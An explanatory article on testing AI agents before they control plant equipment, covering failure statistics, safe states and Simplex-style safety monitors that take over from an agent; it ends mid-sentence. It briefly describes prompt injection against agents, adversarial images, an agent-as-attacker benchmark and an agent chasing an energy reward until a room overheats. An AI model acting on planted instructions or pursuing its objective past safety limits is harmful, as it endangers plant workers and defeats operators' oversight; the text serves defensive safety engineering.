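# Red-team testing and fail-safe demonstration for AI agents before they control physical equipment

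## Physical control systems, AI agents and what failing safely means

Red-team testing and fail-safe demonstration check how an AI agent and the machinery around it behave when something breaks or someone attacks, before the agent may move a valve, motor, vehicle or robot. An AI agent is a system built on a learned model that chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and try to make the system behave dangerously. In a fail-safe demonstration, engineers deliberately cause a failure and check that the equipment ends up in a harmless condition. Most of the vocabulary comes from control engineering and dependable computing research, which are both decades older than AI agents.

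### One control loop

A physical control system consists of the sensors, controllers and actuators that keep a machine or process in a desired state. Such systems are part of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors and runs physical processes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the basic control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller, which compares it with a target, called the setpoint, and calculates a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command. This changes the process, and therefore what the sensor measures next.

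For example, a controller might keep a water tank half full. When a gauge shows that the level is five centimetres low, the controller opens the inlet valve a little further. The water rises, and at a later check the controller partly closes the valve.

In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly runs one short routine. *PLCBench* (2026), a benchmark built around such controllers, describes how in each pass, or scan, the PLC reads its sensor values, evaluates its control logic using stored state and operator settings, and sends new commands to the actuators. Because every scan uses the operator settings, a PLC will hold a process at a bad setpoint as steadily as at a good one.

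Supervisory software sits above the PLCs. It collects readings from many controllers, displays them to operators and passes setpoints down. In one NIST example, a control centre polls its field sites at intervals such as 5 or 60 seconds. Control loops can also be nested, with one loop determining the setpoint of another, and their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. An agent that adjusts setpoints is in effect another outer loop around the existing ones.

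An interlock is a simple device or function that blocks a dangerous action whatever the controller commands. On the tank it could be a separate float switch, wired to cut the inlet pump when the water nears the rim. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites use a more elaborate version, the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves or breakers and shuts the process down when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Designers traditionally kept these systems physically and logically separate from the ordinary controls, so that a control failure could not disable the protection. According to NIST, some newer products let the safety and control systems exchange data or combine them in one device. Anyone connecting an AI agent needs to know which arrangement the plant has, because the agent, or whoever has taken it over, might be able to change an interlock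 it can reach over the network.

### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers often sort a plant's equipment by the Purdue model, whose levels run from field devices at the bottom to business networks at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses these levels to show where AI is already used or could be used. Nine government agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued this guidance jointly.

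| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers such as PLCs | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance load or help maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory software and operator screens for one process or line | Early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision and records for the whole site | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
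| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents for workflow, analysis of plant data |

Most models at levels 0 to 3 are predictive, and most at levels 4 and 5 are language models, which may work on data that has already left the OT network. Nearly all the systems in the table give advice or raise an alarm, and a person then decides what to do. The small models at level 1 come closest to acting on their own. An AI agent with authority over equipment would go further, by working directly at level 1 or 2 or by sending commands down from higher levels, which the agencies want operators to limit unless a human is in the loop.

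### Three kinds of agent

A reinforcement-learning controller learns by trial and error, usually in simulation, to earn a high score on a measure such as energy saved. In operation, it reads measurements and outputs setpoints or direct commands at regular intervals. These outputs have the same form as an ordinary controller's, so an engineer can easily cap or override them. But the engineer can't tell from a plausible output how the model arrived at it, and a bad policy can look normal for a long time.

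A vision-language-action model turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Listing forbidden outputs is much harder for this kind of model, because the same arm movement is harmless over an empty table and dangerous when someone is leaning across it. Any check therefore has to cover the scene as well as the command.

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are requests to other software, and one of those tools may write a value to a PLC. *PLCBench* describes an agent as a model combined with a prompt, a set of tools, a history and a program called the runner. In each turn the model selects one action, the runner validates and executes it, and the resulting observation goes back to the model for the next turn. The runner is therefore a natural place for a check, though a check there covers only what its programmers thought to exclude. *Control Industrial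 Automation System with Large Language Model Agents* (Xia, Jazdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework of this type, built at the University of Stuttgart for end-to-end control of industrial automation. The aim is a production system that people can configure in ordinary language and that can respond to events nobody programmed in advance. This flexibility makes the agent attractive, but it also makes its behaviour hard to enumerate before a test.

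Few such systems have left the laboratory, according to the published record. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) screened 2,341 publications on agents built around language models and similar large models, and analysed 88 of them. Three quarters of the 88 described prototypes or early validation, and only eight (9.1%) offered evidence oriented towards deployment. Most of the systems assisted users, monitored equipment or optimised a process, and fewer did the planning and scheduling that older industrial agents did. The limitations reported most often were poor generalisation, hallucination and unstable output, scarce data, and slow response. A literature survey misses systems that companies run without publishing, so the count is a better guide to the published evidence than to the number of agents in use.

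### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday speech uses almost interchangeably. The distinction matters for testing. A fault is a cause, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure is wrong behaviour visible from outside. If deposits on the tank's level gauge make the controller store a level lower than the true one, the deposits are the fault and the stored level is the error. If the tank then overflows, the overflow is the failure.

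The chain from fault to error to failure can stop at any step. A fault may lie dormant until a particular input activates it. An error may disappear when a new value overwrites it, or do no harm because a redundant component catches it. So a system may complete a test run successfully despite faults, and even errors, that didn't cause a failure in that run. The chain also repeats at each scale. When the gauge fails by giving a false reading, that reading is an error within the larger system of tank, pump and controller.

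Avižienis and colleagues also sorted failures by their form: output can have the wrong content, arrive too early or too late, stop, or become erratic. Any of these failures is worse if the system doesn't signal it. When a controller stops sending output and raises an alarm, operators have a chance to step in that they wouldn't have if it kept sending plausible but wrong output.

In the same scheme, an intrusion attempt is an external fault with a malicious purpose, and it usually needs an existing internal fault, called a vulnerability, to do damage. This is why fault testing and red-teaming overlap so much in practice. A drifting sensor and a falsified sensor reading can put the same wrong number into a controller, but an attacker can choose the worst moment to do it.

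The taxonomy includes specification faults, where a system meets its specification but the result is still unacceptable. These are one problem among many in conventional control software, but they may well be the main one for a learned agent whose "specification" is a reward function or a paragraph of instructions. For example, an agent trained to save energy could let a storeroom overheat even though none of its parts had failed.

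When an agent runs equipment, trouble can start in five places:

- The agent's output may be wrong, late or missing. A language model can produce a false but plausible value, and its developers usually build in some randomness, so the same situation need not produce the same command twice.
- Its inputs may mislead it. A gauge drifts, a camera lens gets dirty, the process changes until it no longer resembles the training data, or an attacker plants text that the agent treats as an instruction.
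- The equipment may not obey. A valve sticks or a motor overheats, and a correct command has no effect or the wrong one.
- Communications may lose, delay or repeat a message. NIST describes how the loss of a microwave link in a power company's control network could take a large generating unit offline, cut power at a substation and set off a cascade of blackouts.
- The people supervising may miss the problem or be unable to take over. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and that false alarms wear down their attention.

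These combine, and a plant's existing procedures tend to have gaps in how they handle the combinations. The agencies say that adding AI to an OT network inevitably creates new failure states for the whole system.

### The safe state depends on the process

A safe state is a condition of the equipment in which the hazard under consideration cannot develop. A metal press reaches a safe state when its power is cut, because the ram stops. Pilz, a maker of machine-safety equipment, describes removal of power as the usual safe state in today's safety controls, but adds that a hard stop may create other hazards. An aircraft in flight cannot be made safe this way, because stopping its engines causes an emergency. A pump that cools a reactor or a furnace has to keep running after everything else has shut down, because there is still heat to remove.

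Nobody can identify the safe state by looking at the agent alone. When a language-model agent crashes, it stops issuing commands, which may count as a clean halt in software. But the last setpoint it wrote may stay in force in the plant and keep a valve open, and whether that is harmless depends on what is flowing through the valve.

A design is fail-safe if a failure leads to a safe state. It is fail-operational if it keeps working after a failure, which is necessary when stopping would itself be dangerous. Graceful degradation lies between the two, with the system continuing at reduced performance. The standard example is a car engine's limp-home mode, which lets the driver finish the trip slowly. In a plant, degrading often means switching to the fallback, which is the simpler controller, procedure or person that takes over when the agent fails or is removed. *Artificial Intelligence Risk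 Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a NIST concept note for a planned profile on critical infrastructure, lists both graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the sector's stringent requirements.

Usage of these words varies between industries, and even within the car industry, as Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found when they compared published definitions. Their own version is precise enough to test against. They call a state safe if the system poses no unreasonable risk in it. For a given combination of faults $f$, they set $o(f)=1$ if the system stays in a safe state and still performs its function, $o(f)=0$ if it is in a safe state but no longer performs the function, and $o(f)=-1$ otherwise. They then compare the performance still available, $p_a(f)$, with the nominal performance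 of a fault-free system, $p_{nom}$:

- fail-operational: $o(f)=1$ and $p_a(f) \geq p_{nom}$
- fail-degraded: $o(f)=1$ and $p_a(f) < p_{nom}$
- fail-safe: $o(f)=0$
- fail-unsafe: $o(f)=-1$

One example is an electronic steering system in which two motors, A and B, share the work. When motor A develops a fault, a protective mechanism stops it from applying torque, so motor A by itself is fail-safe. If motor B can supply all the torque the car requires, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B can supply less than that, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If B can't supply even that much, the car is in danger even though motor A failed safely. The same reasoning applies to an agent that "safely" shuts itself off.

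The label also applies only to a particular combination of faults. A single combination that the designers did not cover is enough to invalidate a claim about the whole system, and 20 distinct faults, each present or absent, give $2^{20}$ combinations, or about a million. Stolte and colleagues concede that knowing them all is "challenging to say the least". They also assume that the specification is sufficient and that the designers have considered every limitation of the technology. Those assumptions are a reasonable starting point for a steering motor, but much of what a tester wants to know about a learned agent is whether they hold. A claim that such an agent fails safely should therefore specify the faults and conditions to which it applies.

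### Why physical action changes testing

A backup can usually restore a file that a software agent deletes by mistake, but an agent controlling physical equipment can make mistakes that can't be undone, such as mixing the wrong chemicals or injuring someone. Even restarting a component, a routine fix in office computing, is often unacceptable in operational technology (OT), according to NIST, because many processes run continuously and operators must plan outages days or weeks ahead.

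Then there is time. The process safety time is the time between a fault and the harm it causes if nothing intervenes, and every protective response has to fit inside it:

$$t_{detect} + t_{decide} + t_{act} < t_{process\ safety}$$

Suppose a tank will overflow 40 seconds after its inlet valve jams open. If the system needs 5 seconds to detect the fault, the agent needs 20 to choose a response and a shut-off valve needs 10 to close, the margin is 5 seconds. If the agent takes 30 seconds on a busy day, the tank will overflow even if the agent's answer is correct. A test that scores only the content of the agent's answers would miss this failure.

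Physical trials are also harder to repeat than software tests, which a tester can run thousands of times from an identical starting point. Each run on real equipment takes time, wears out parts, may put someone at risk, and never begins from quite the same state. This is most limiting for language-model agents, because their output is partly random, so testers need more repetitions.

Testing an agent before it controls a plant differs from testing the plant's defences against hackers, although both may involve AI and a PLC. In *PLCBench*, the agent is the attacker, and the benchmark measures whether it can turn access to a controller into a sustained physical effect. A plant operator preparing for handover is testing an agent with authorised access. The test should show what happens when a sensor gives false readings, a link drops or an outsider manipulates the agent, and whether the fallback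 then works. A secure network helps but doesn't remove the need for these tests, because a manipulated agent acts with its own valid access. The tests can also adopt *PLCBench*'s practice of recording messages to the controller separately from the behaviour of the process, since a controller can accept a command without the valve moving.

The evidence comes in several forms. Statistical theory sets limits on what a run of trials without failure can establish. Mathematical proof can show, for a model of the plant, that an independent safety controller will take over in time. Engineers search for failures in simulation, sometimes with a digital twin, a simulation kept matched to a particular physical system. They also use fault injection, which means deliberately introducing a defined fault and recording the response. Red teams look for the inputs and moments an adversary would choose. Trials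 on real equipment test the stops and fallbacks themselves, and case reports describe what agents have done once in control. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, can draw on this evidence to justify letting the agent act within an operating envelope, the stated range of conditions and commands it is permitted.

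## What failure-free testing can prove

An agent that fails once in every thousand tasks has a 90% chance of passing a hundred tests in a row. A short run of passed tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent is reliable, and the number of tests needed can be calculated with basic probability.

### How many trials a claim needs

Let $p$ be the chance that the agent fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't change the chances in the next, the agent passes $n$ trials in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. A tester who wants to claim at 95% confidence that the failure chance is below $p$ needs a test that an agent at or above that limit would pass at most 5% of the time:

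$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln(0.05)$ is close to $-3$, so the tester needs about $3/p$ trials. Conversely, $n$ trials without a failure support a claim that the failure chance is below about $3/n$.

By the exact formula, it takes 2,995 failure-free trials to support a failure chance below 1 in 1,000. For equipment that runs continuously, engineers usually state a failure rate per hour, and by the same reasoning the number of failure-free hours needed is three divided by that rate. Supporting a rate below one failure per million hours takes about 3 million failure-free hours, or about 340 years on one unit.

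The 95% means that an agent that fails at least once in 1,000 trials on average has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. Good agents can also fail the test. An agent that fails once in 2,000 trials on average has half the failure rate the claim allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing all 2,995 trials without a failure. For an agent that fails once in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

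A tester can plan to allow one failure, but then needs about 4,740 trials to support the same claim. The tester has to decide this before testing starts. If the tester plans 2,995 trials and extends the test to 4,740 only after seeing a failure, an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit passes nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%.

### Very low failure rates

Some industries set far stricter requirements. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the usual figure for civil airliners as less than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. This is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

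Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing to this level would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a $10^{-9}$ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission runs for an average of $10^{10}$ hours before it fails. On average, a tester would wait more than a million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They noted that budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

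Finding and fixing bugs does not bring a program to the required reliability in a practical amount of time. Butler and Finelli studied a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Extending that trend, they estimated that the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but that finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explained that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution.

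Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a perfect record implies for someone with no earlier opinion about the system. After $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$R(t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

Setting $t=t_0$ gives a probability of one half. After a thousand failure-free hours of testing, the system therefore has a 50% chance of running another thousand without failure, and the same chance for $10^9$ hours requires $10^9$ failure-free hours of testing.

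*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the $n$-trials formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars have a fatality rate no higher than this, a developer would need 275 million miles without a fatality, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough to test for those. Testing works well for moderate failure rates. If an agent's worst mistake would spoil a batch, the operator may only need to show that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

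### Four assumptions

All these figures depend on four assumptions that are in doubt for AI agents: the trials are independent, test conditions match those in use, the system stays the same, and the tester recognises every failure.

Failures tend to cluster. A robot arm that drops parts when low sun shines into its camera may drop every part for an hour and none for the rest of the day, so 300 trials on a cloudy morning are closer to one trial than to 300. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, used a model with two parameters: $x$, the overall chance of failure, and $\lambda$, the chance that another failure follows a failure. The probability of $n$ successes in a row is then

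$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

If $\lambda=x$, the trials are independent and this reduces to $(1-x)^n$. A system that fails 1% of the time would then pass 300 tests in a row only about 5% of the time. With $\lambda=0.99$ and the same failure rate, it would pass 96% of the time, and the test would be almost worthless. Testers of language-model agents can easily end up with trials this correlated. Running one prompt 3,000 times measures how random the agent's output is in one situation but leaves other situations untested.

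Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated the lowest confidence that an assessor with some doubt about independence could justify. As the failure-free run got longer, this confidence first rose and then fell back towards zero. A very long failure-free run can also come from a long spell of easy conditions, which even an unreliable system would survive.

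Test conditions need to match use because a failure rate is an average over the situations a system meets, weighted by how often it meets them. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that test cases have to be statistically representative of use, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment into a prediction for another. An attacker deliberately changes how often each situation occurs. If one camera image in a billion makes a robot swing its arm the wrong way, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but someone who finds that image can show it to the robot every time. The probability of failure under attack can therefore be close to 1 even if the average failure rate is very low, and a larger random sample puts no limit on that probability.

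Trials also count only for the system that went through them. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to regain confidence after a repair except another long run without failure. For an AI agent, the system includes the model, the prompt, the tools and the runner. A new sentence in the prompt or a model update installed by the supplier can change the failure rate by an unknown amount. Unless someone can show that the change did no harm, the count of failure-free trials goes back to zero, so operators need rules for retesting. An agent that keeps a history can change even during a test, because its earlier decisions can affect later ones. If testers clear that history before every trial, they are testing a different agent from the one that will run in the plant.

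Finally, someone has to decide whether each trial was a failure. If the checker notices only a share $d$ of the failures, the supported limit rises from $3/n$ to $3/(dn)$, so missing half the failures doubles the limit. As Butler and Finelli pointed out, judging an output can take much longer than producing it, and sometimes the right answer is unclear. Salako and Muhammad discuss a car's safety monitor that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. The mistake is obvious when the monitor allows a movement and the car hits something, but when it brakes and nothing happens, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. An agent that shuts down a pump as a precaution creates the same problem.

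Even when nobody disputes that a failure occurred, assessors can underestimate how much more testing they need if the log omits the failure's type. Salako and Muhammad compared assessors who knew whether each failure was a false alarm or a missed danger with assessors who knew only that a failure had happened. Before any failure, both groups needed the same amount of evidence. In one example, the monitor failed once after about $9 \times 10^{11}$ correct decisions. Assessors who knew the type needed roughly $10^{13}$ further successes to restore their earlier confidence, about a thousand times more than the others. The calculation without types was meant to be cautious but was far too optimistic. The numbers are huge because the example's targets are extreme, but recording each failure's type takes little effort.

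### Starting with evidence from before the test

The basic formula doesn't account for anything engineers knew before the first trial. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor expresses that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But when tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior, which the assessor may have chosen for mathematical convenience.

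Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by using only the part of the prior that the assessor can defend. For example, the assessor might have a confidence $\theta$ that the failure chance is no higher than a design target $\varepsilon$, which is stricter than the limit $p$ to be shown. The method then finds, among all the priors that fit this statement, the one that gives the least support to the claim. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved that after $n$ trials without failure, the worst case has only two possibilities. With probability $\theta$ the system sits exactly at the target, and otherwise it sits just beyond the limit. Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence $c$ that the failure chance is within $p$:

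$$c=\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Solving for $n$ when $p$ and $\varepsilon$ are small gives

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

With the same limit of 1 in 1,000, a design target of 1 in 100,000 and $c=0.95$, an assessor who was already 90% confident that the system meets the target needs about 750 trials instead of 2,995. An assessor who was 50% confident needs about 2,970, nearly the same as without a prior, and one who was 10% confident needs about 5,190. For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues calculated 69 million miles at 90% prior confidence and 476 million at 10%, compared with RAND's 275 million.

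So good prior evidence cuts the required testing to about a quarter, which helps at 1 in 1,000 but does little at $10^{-9}$. With this form of prior, no amount of failure-free testing can support a claim stricter than $\varepsilon$. Failures also increase the required testing more than they do in the classical calculation. In one example with 43 fatalities, the conservative method required 79 billion miles and the classical one 5 billion.

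To justify the 90%, Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods. A developer's track record is a weaker basis. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success at $(n+1)/(n+2)$ if a development method has succeeded in all $n$ of its earlier projects and nothing else is known, so eight successes out of eight would give 90%. But a project counts as a success only if its product met the design target, and showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 by testing takes about 300,000 failure-free trials per product. Few industrial agents have any published deployment evidence, so probably nobody could make this argument for a language-model agent today.

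Zhao and colleagues extended the method to updates and new locations. Suppose version A has driven the 69 million miles without a fatality, and the developer releases version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no less safe than A, B needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is far more than A needed because the assessor had 90% confidence in A's design target but is only 80% confident that B is no worse than A. A developer who can say only that a new model is probably no worse therefore gains little from the old model's record.

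### Fleets and faster tests

Identical units can accumulate the hours in parallel. A hundred would reach 3 million hours in about three and a half years, and a thousand would take four months. Every unit has to run the same version in conditions that represent the intended use. If all the units call one hosted model, updating that model resets the count for the whole fleet.

A fleet usually doesn't exist before approval, and deploying one to collect evidence exposes people to the risk the test was supposed to measure. Salako and Muhammad therefore recommend releasing units in stages, starting with a few whose failure-free operation justifies adding more.

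Skipping the hours in which nothing happens shortens testing the most. Butler and Finelli showed that if each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their $10^{-9}$ requirement would take over a million years for a system that handles ten inputs per second, but about 32 years for a system that handles one input an hour and 16 months for a system that handles one a day. They warned that systems with less frequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, which reduces the time saved.

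Testers could check an agent that adjusts setpoints once an hour much faster on computers than in the plant. For this agent, a limit of one wrong decision per million hours is one per million decisions, so testers need about 3 million decisions without an error. At ten seconds each, these take about a year on one computer or three and a half days on a hundred, compared with 340 years in the plant. The result covers only the agent's decisions, not valves or wiring. It also depends on having 3 million realistic situations and a reliable way to judge the answers. If testers include more hard cases than the plant would produce, they have to correct for that, as rare-event simulation does.

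Protective functions suit this approach best because they only have to work on demand. Suppose a plant needs its emergency shut-off about once a year, and the shut-off must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. Waiting for 3,000 real demands would take 3,000 years, but a test rig that stages one every ten minutes would finish in three weeks. The staged emergencies have to resemble real ones, including ones caused by the agent.

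Even for this kind of function, UK nuclear guidelines cited by Littlewood and Strigini did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower failure rate had to achieve it with separate, redundant protection. An operator can treat an AI agent the same way, by claiming only a failure rate that tests can support and relying on a simpler device, which engineers can analyse completely, for any further reduction in risk.

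## Proving that an independent safety controller will take over

When tests can't show that an AI agent is reliable enough, engineers can base the safety claim on a simpler controller. The agent runs the equipment in normal conditions, and the controller, which is built separately, takes over before the agent's mistakes can cause harm. Engineers then have to prove that the controller will take over in time and can always recover the equipment from that point, which they can do without knowing how the agent works.

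### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and others, and credit Lui Sha with applying it to aerospace in 2001 under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". Engineers now call the wider family of methods run-time assurance, because the checking happens while the system operates. A Simplex system has these parts:

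- The unverified controller does the useful work. It can be an AI agent, a complicated program or a person.
- The safety controller is simple enough to analyse fully, and its only job is to keep the equipment out of danger. It is a fallback with a proof attached.
- The monitor compares the state of the equipment with a precomputed boundary and operates a switch that determines which controller's commands reach the actuators.

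*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a safety controller taking over a fighter jet in real use. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the unverified controller, and the safety controller was a single manoeuvre planned in advance.

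Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They had measured when pilots would pull up on their own, and considered an automatic recovery justified only if less than 1.5 seconds remained. One pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Plant operators can also bypass a troublesome interlock, so a monitor that intervenes too often may end up providing no protection.

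The proof depends on the difference between a state that is acceptable now and one that will stay acceptable. A state is recoverable if the safety controller, starting from there, can keep the equipment within its limits from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brake can save it. If $a$ is the strongest braking available and $d$ the distance to the wall, the recoverable speeds are those with

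$$\frac{v^2}{2a} \leq d$$

Any delay $\tau$ before the brakes act adds $v\tau$ to the left side. A factory cart at its top speed of 1 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 2 m/s every second, stops in 25 cm. If the brakes start half a second late, it needs 75 cm, including the 50 cm it travels during the delay.

### The switching rule

Let $R$ be the set of recoverable states and $F(x,u)$ the state that the equipment will reach by the next check if it is now in state $x$ and receives command $u$. At each check, the monitor applies this rule to the agent's command:

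$$\text{pass } u \text{ if } F(x,u)\in R,\quad \text{otherwise use the safety controller}$$

The proof has two cases. If the monitor passes the command, the next state is in $R$ because the monitor has checked that it is. If the safety controller acts, the next state is in $R$ because engineers defined $R$ to guarantee this. So a system that starts in $R$ never leaves it, whatever the agent does.

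The proof covers cases that a long run of passed tests can't. An attacker who finds the one image in a billion that confuses the agent still can't push the equipment out of $R$. The proof also holds after a change of model or prompt, because it doesn't depend on either. Hobbs and colleagues add that run-time assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

A tank whose only variable is the water level shows how the rule accounts for the delay. The rim is at 200 cm, and the fully open inlet raises the level by at most 0.5 cm per second. The safety controller closes a shut-off valve, which takes 10 seconds. If water flows at the full rate until the valve has closed, the level rises another 5 cm, so levels up to 195 cm are recoverable.

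The monitor has to act earlier than that. Suppose it checks the level once a second, and the valve starts to move 2 seconds after the monitor decides to close it. The level could rise for 3 seconds between the last check that left the agent in charge and the first movement of the valve. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the usual remedy, which is to shrink the recoverable set by the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time step. With $r$ for the fastest rise and $e$ for the largest gauge error, here 2 cm, the switching level is

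$$L_{switch} = L_{rim} - r\,(t_{check}+t_{delay}+t_{close}) - e$$

or $200 - 0.5 \times 13 - 2 = 191.5$ cm. If the monitor ran in supervisory software that polls the tank once a minute, the switching level would fall to 162 cm, and the agent would lose the use of almost a fifth of the tank. The agent's own response time doesn't appear in the formula, so a slow answer can't delay the shut-off.

The recoverable set is easy to find for a tank, but much harder for a machine with dozens of interacting variables. Engineers can calculate it in advance, but the calculation scales badly and may produce a set much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the recovery at every check and confirm that it ends in a known safe state, such as a vehicle at rest. Longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and model errors. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions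 of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in current switching methods, where checks that look one control period ahead need little computation but become overcautious when the underlying safe region is restrictive.

Even the safety controller doesn't need to be proven safe in advance if the monitor checks its plans. If the controller can't find a new plan that passes, the system keeps following the last one that did. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) proved that such a system is safe and applied it to groups of simulated F-16s controlled by neural networks. The networks sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture still prevented collisions. With this approach, the monitor and its model of the aircraft must be verified instead of the safety controller.

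Designers also have to decide when the agent gets control back. If it does so as soon as the equipment is back inside the boundary, control can switch back and forth and wear out the actuators. Designers can instead keep the safety controller in charge until a further condition is met, such as an operator having looked at the problem. This seems the better default for an AI agent, which may well repeat its mistake if it sees the same inputs again.

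### Gentler intervention and aviation practice

A control barrier function reduces the abruptness of the switch. It is a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

$$\dot h(x,u) \geq -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant that engineers choose. (More general versions replace $\alpha h$ with another increasing function of $h$.) Among the permitted commands, the filter picks the one closest to the command the agent asked for. For the tank, $h$ can be the distance from the level to 191.5 cm. With $\alpha=0.1$ per second, the inlet may run at its full 0.5 cm per second until the water is 5 cm below the limit. At 2 cm below, the filter allows 0.2 cm per second, and at the limit it allows nothing.

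The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that people can use remotely, uses such a filter on code that outside users submit. Checking every program beforehand would take its staff too long, so the filter adjusts the robots' movements just enough to prevent collisions. The filter works only if every safe state has at least one permitted command that the motors can carry out, and showing this is about as hard as finding the recoverable set.

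Aviation has standardized this architecture in ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard applies mainly to uncrewed aircraft with functions, including machine learning, that haven't gone through accepted aviation design assurance. It extends Simplex with an input manager that checks untrusted data before the monitor uses it. It also distinguishes the trigger threshold, where the monitor switches control, from the outer bounds. Crossing the threshold is routine, but crossing an outer bound counts as a failure of the whole safety arrangement.

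Nagarajan and colleagues, writing while the standard was under revision, explain two consequences for designers. First, at every point where the complex function is to operate, there must be a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can then keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer has to build it or forbid operation there, which gives a practical way to define the operating envelope. Second, the safety parts must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed, so designers still need the difficult evidence, but for much simpler components.

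### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose an agent issues one unsafe command every two years, and the interlock behind it fails once in 100 demands. If the two failures are independent, the expected accident rate is $0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.005$ per year, or one accident in 200 years. Tests can support the estimates of the command rate and the interlock failure rate, but they can't directly support the 200-year figure.

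The multiplication is wrong if one cause can produce the unsafe command and disable the interlock at the same time. A stuck level gauge does this if both the agent and the interlock read it, as does an intruder who can reach both over the network. Suppose 5% of the unsafe commands coincide with such a common cause. The accident rate is then

$$0.5 \times (0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.01) \approx 0.030 \text{ per year}$$

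or one accident in about 34 years. The same formula gives these average times between accidents:

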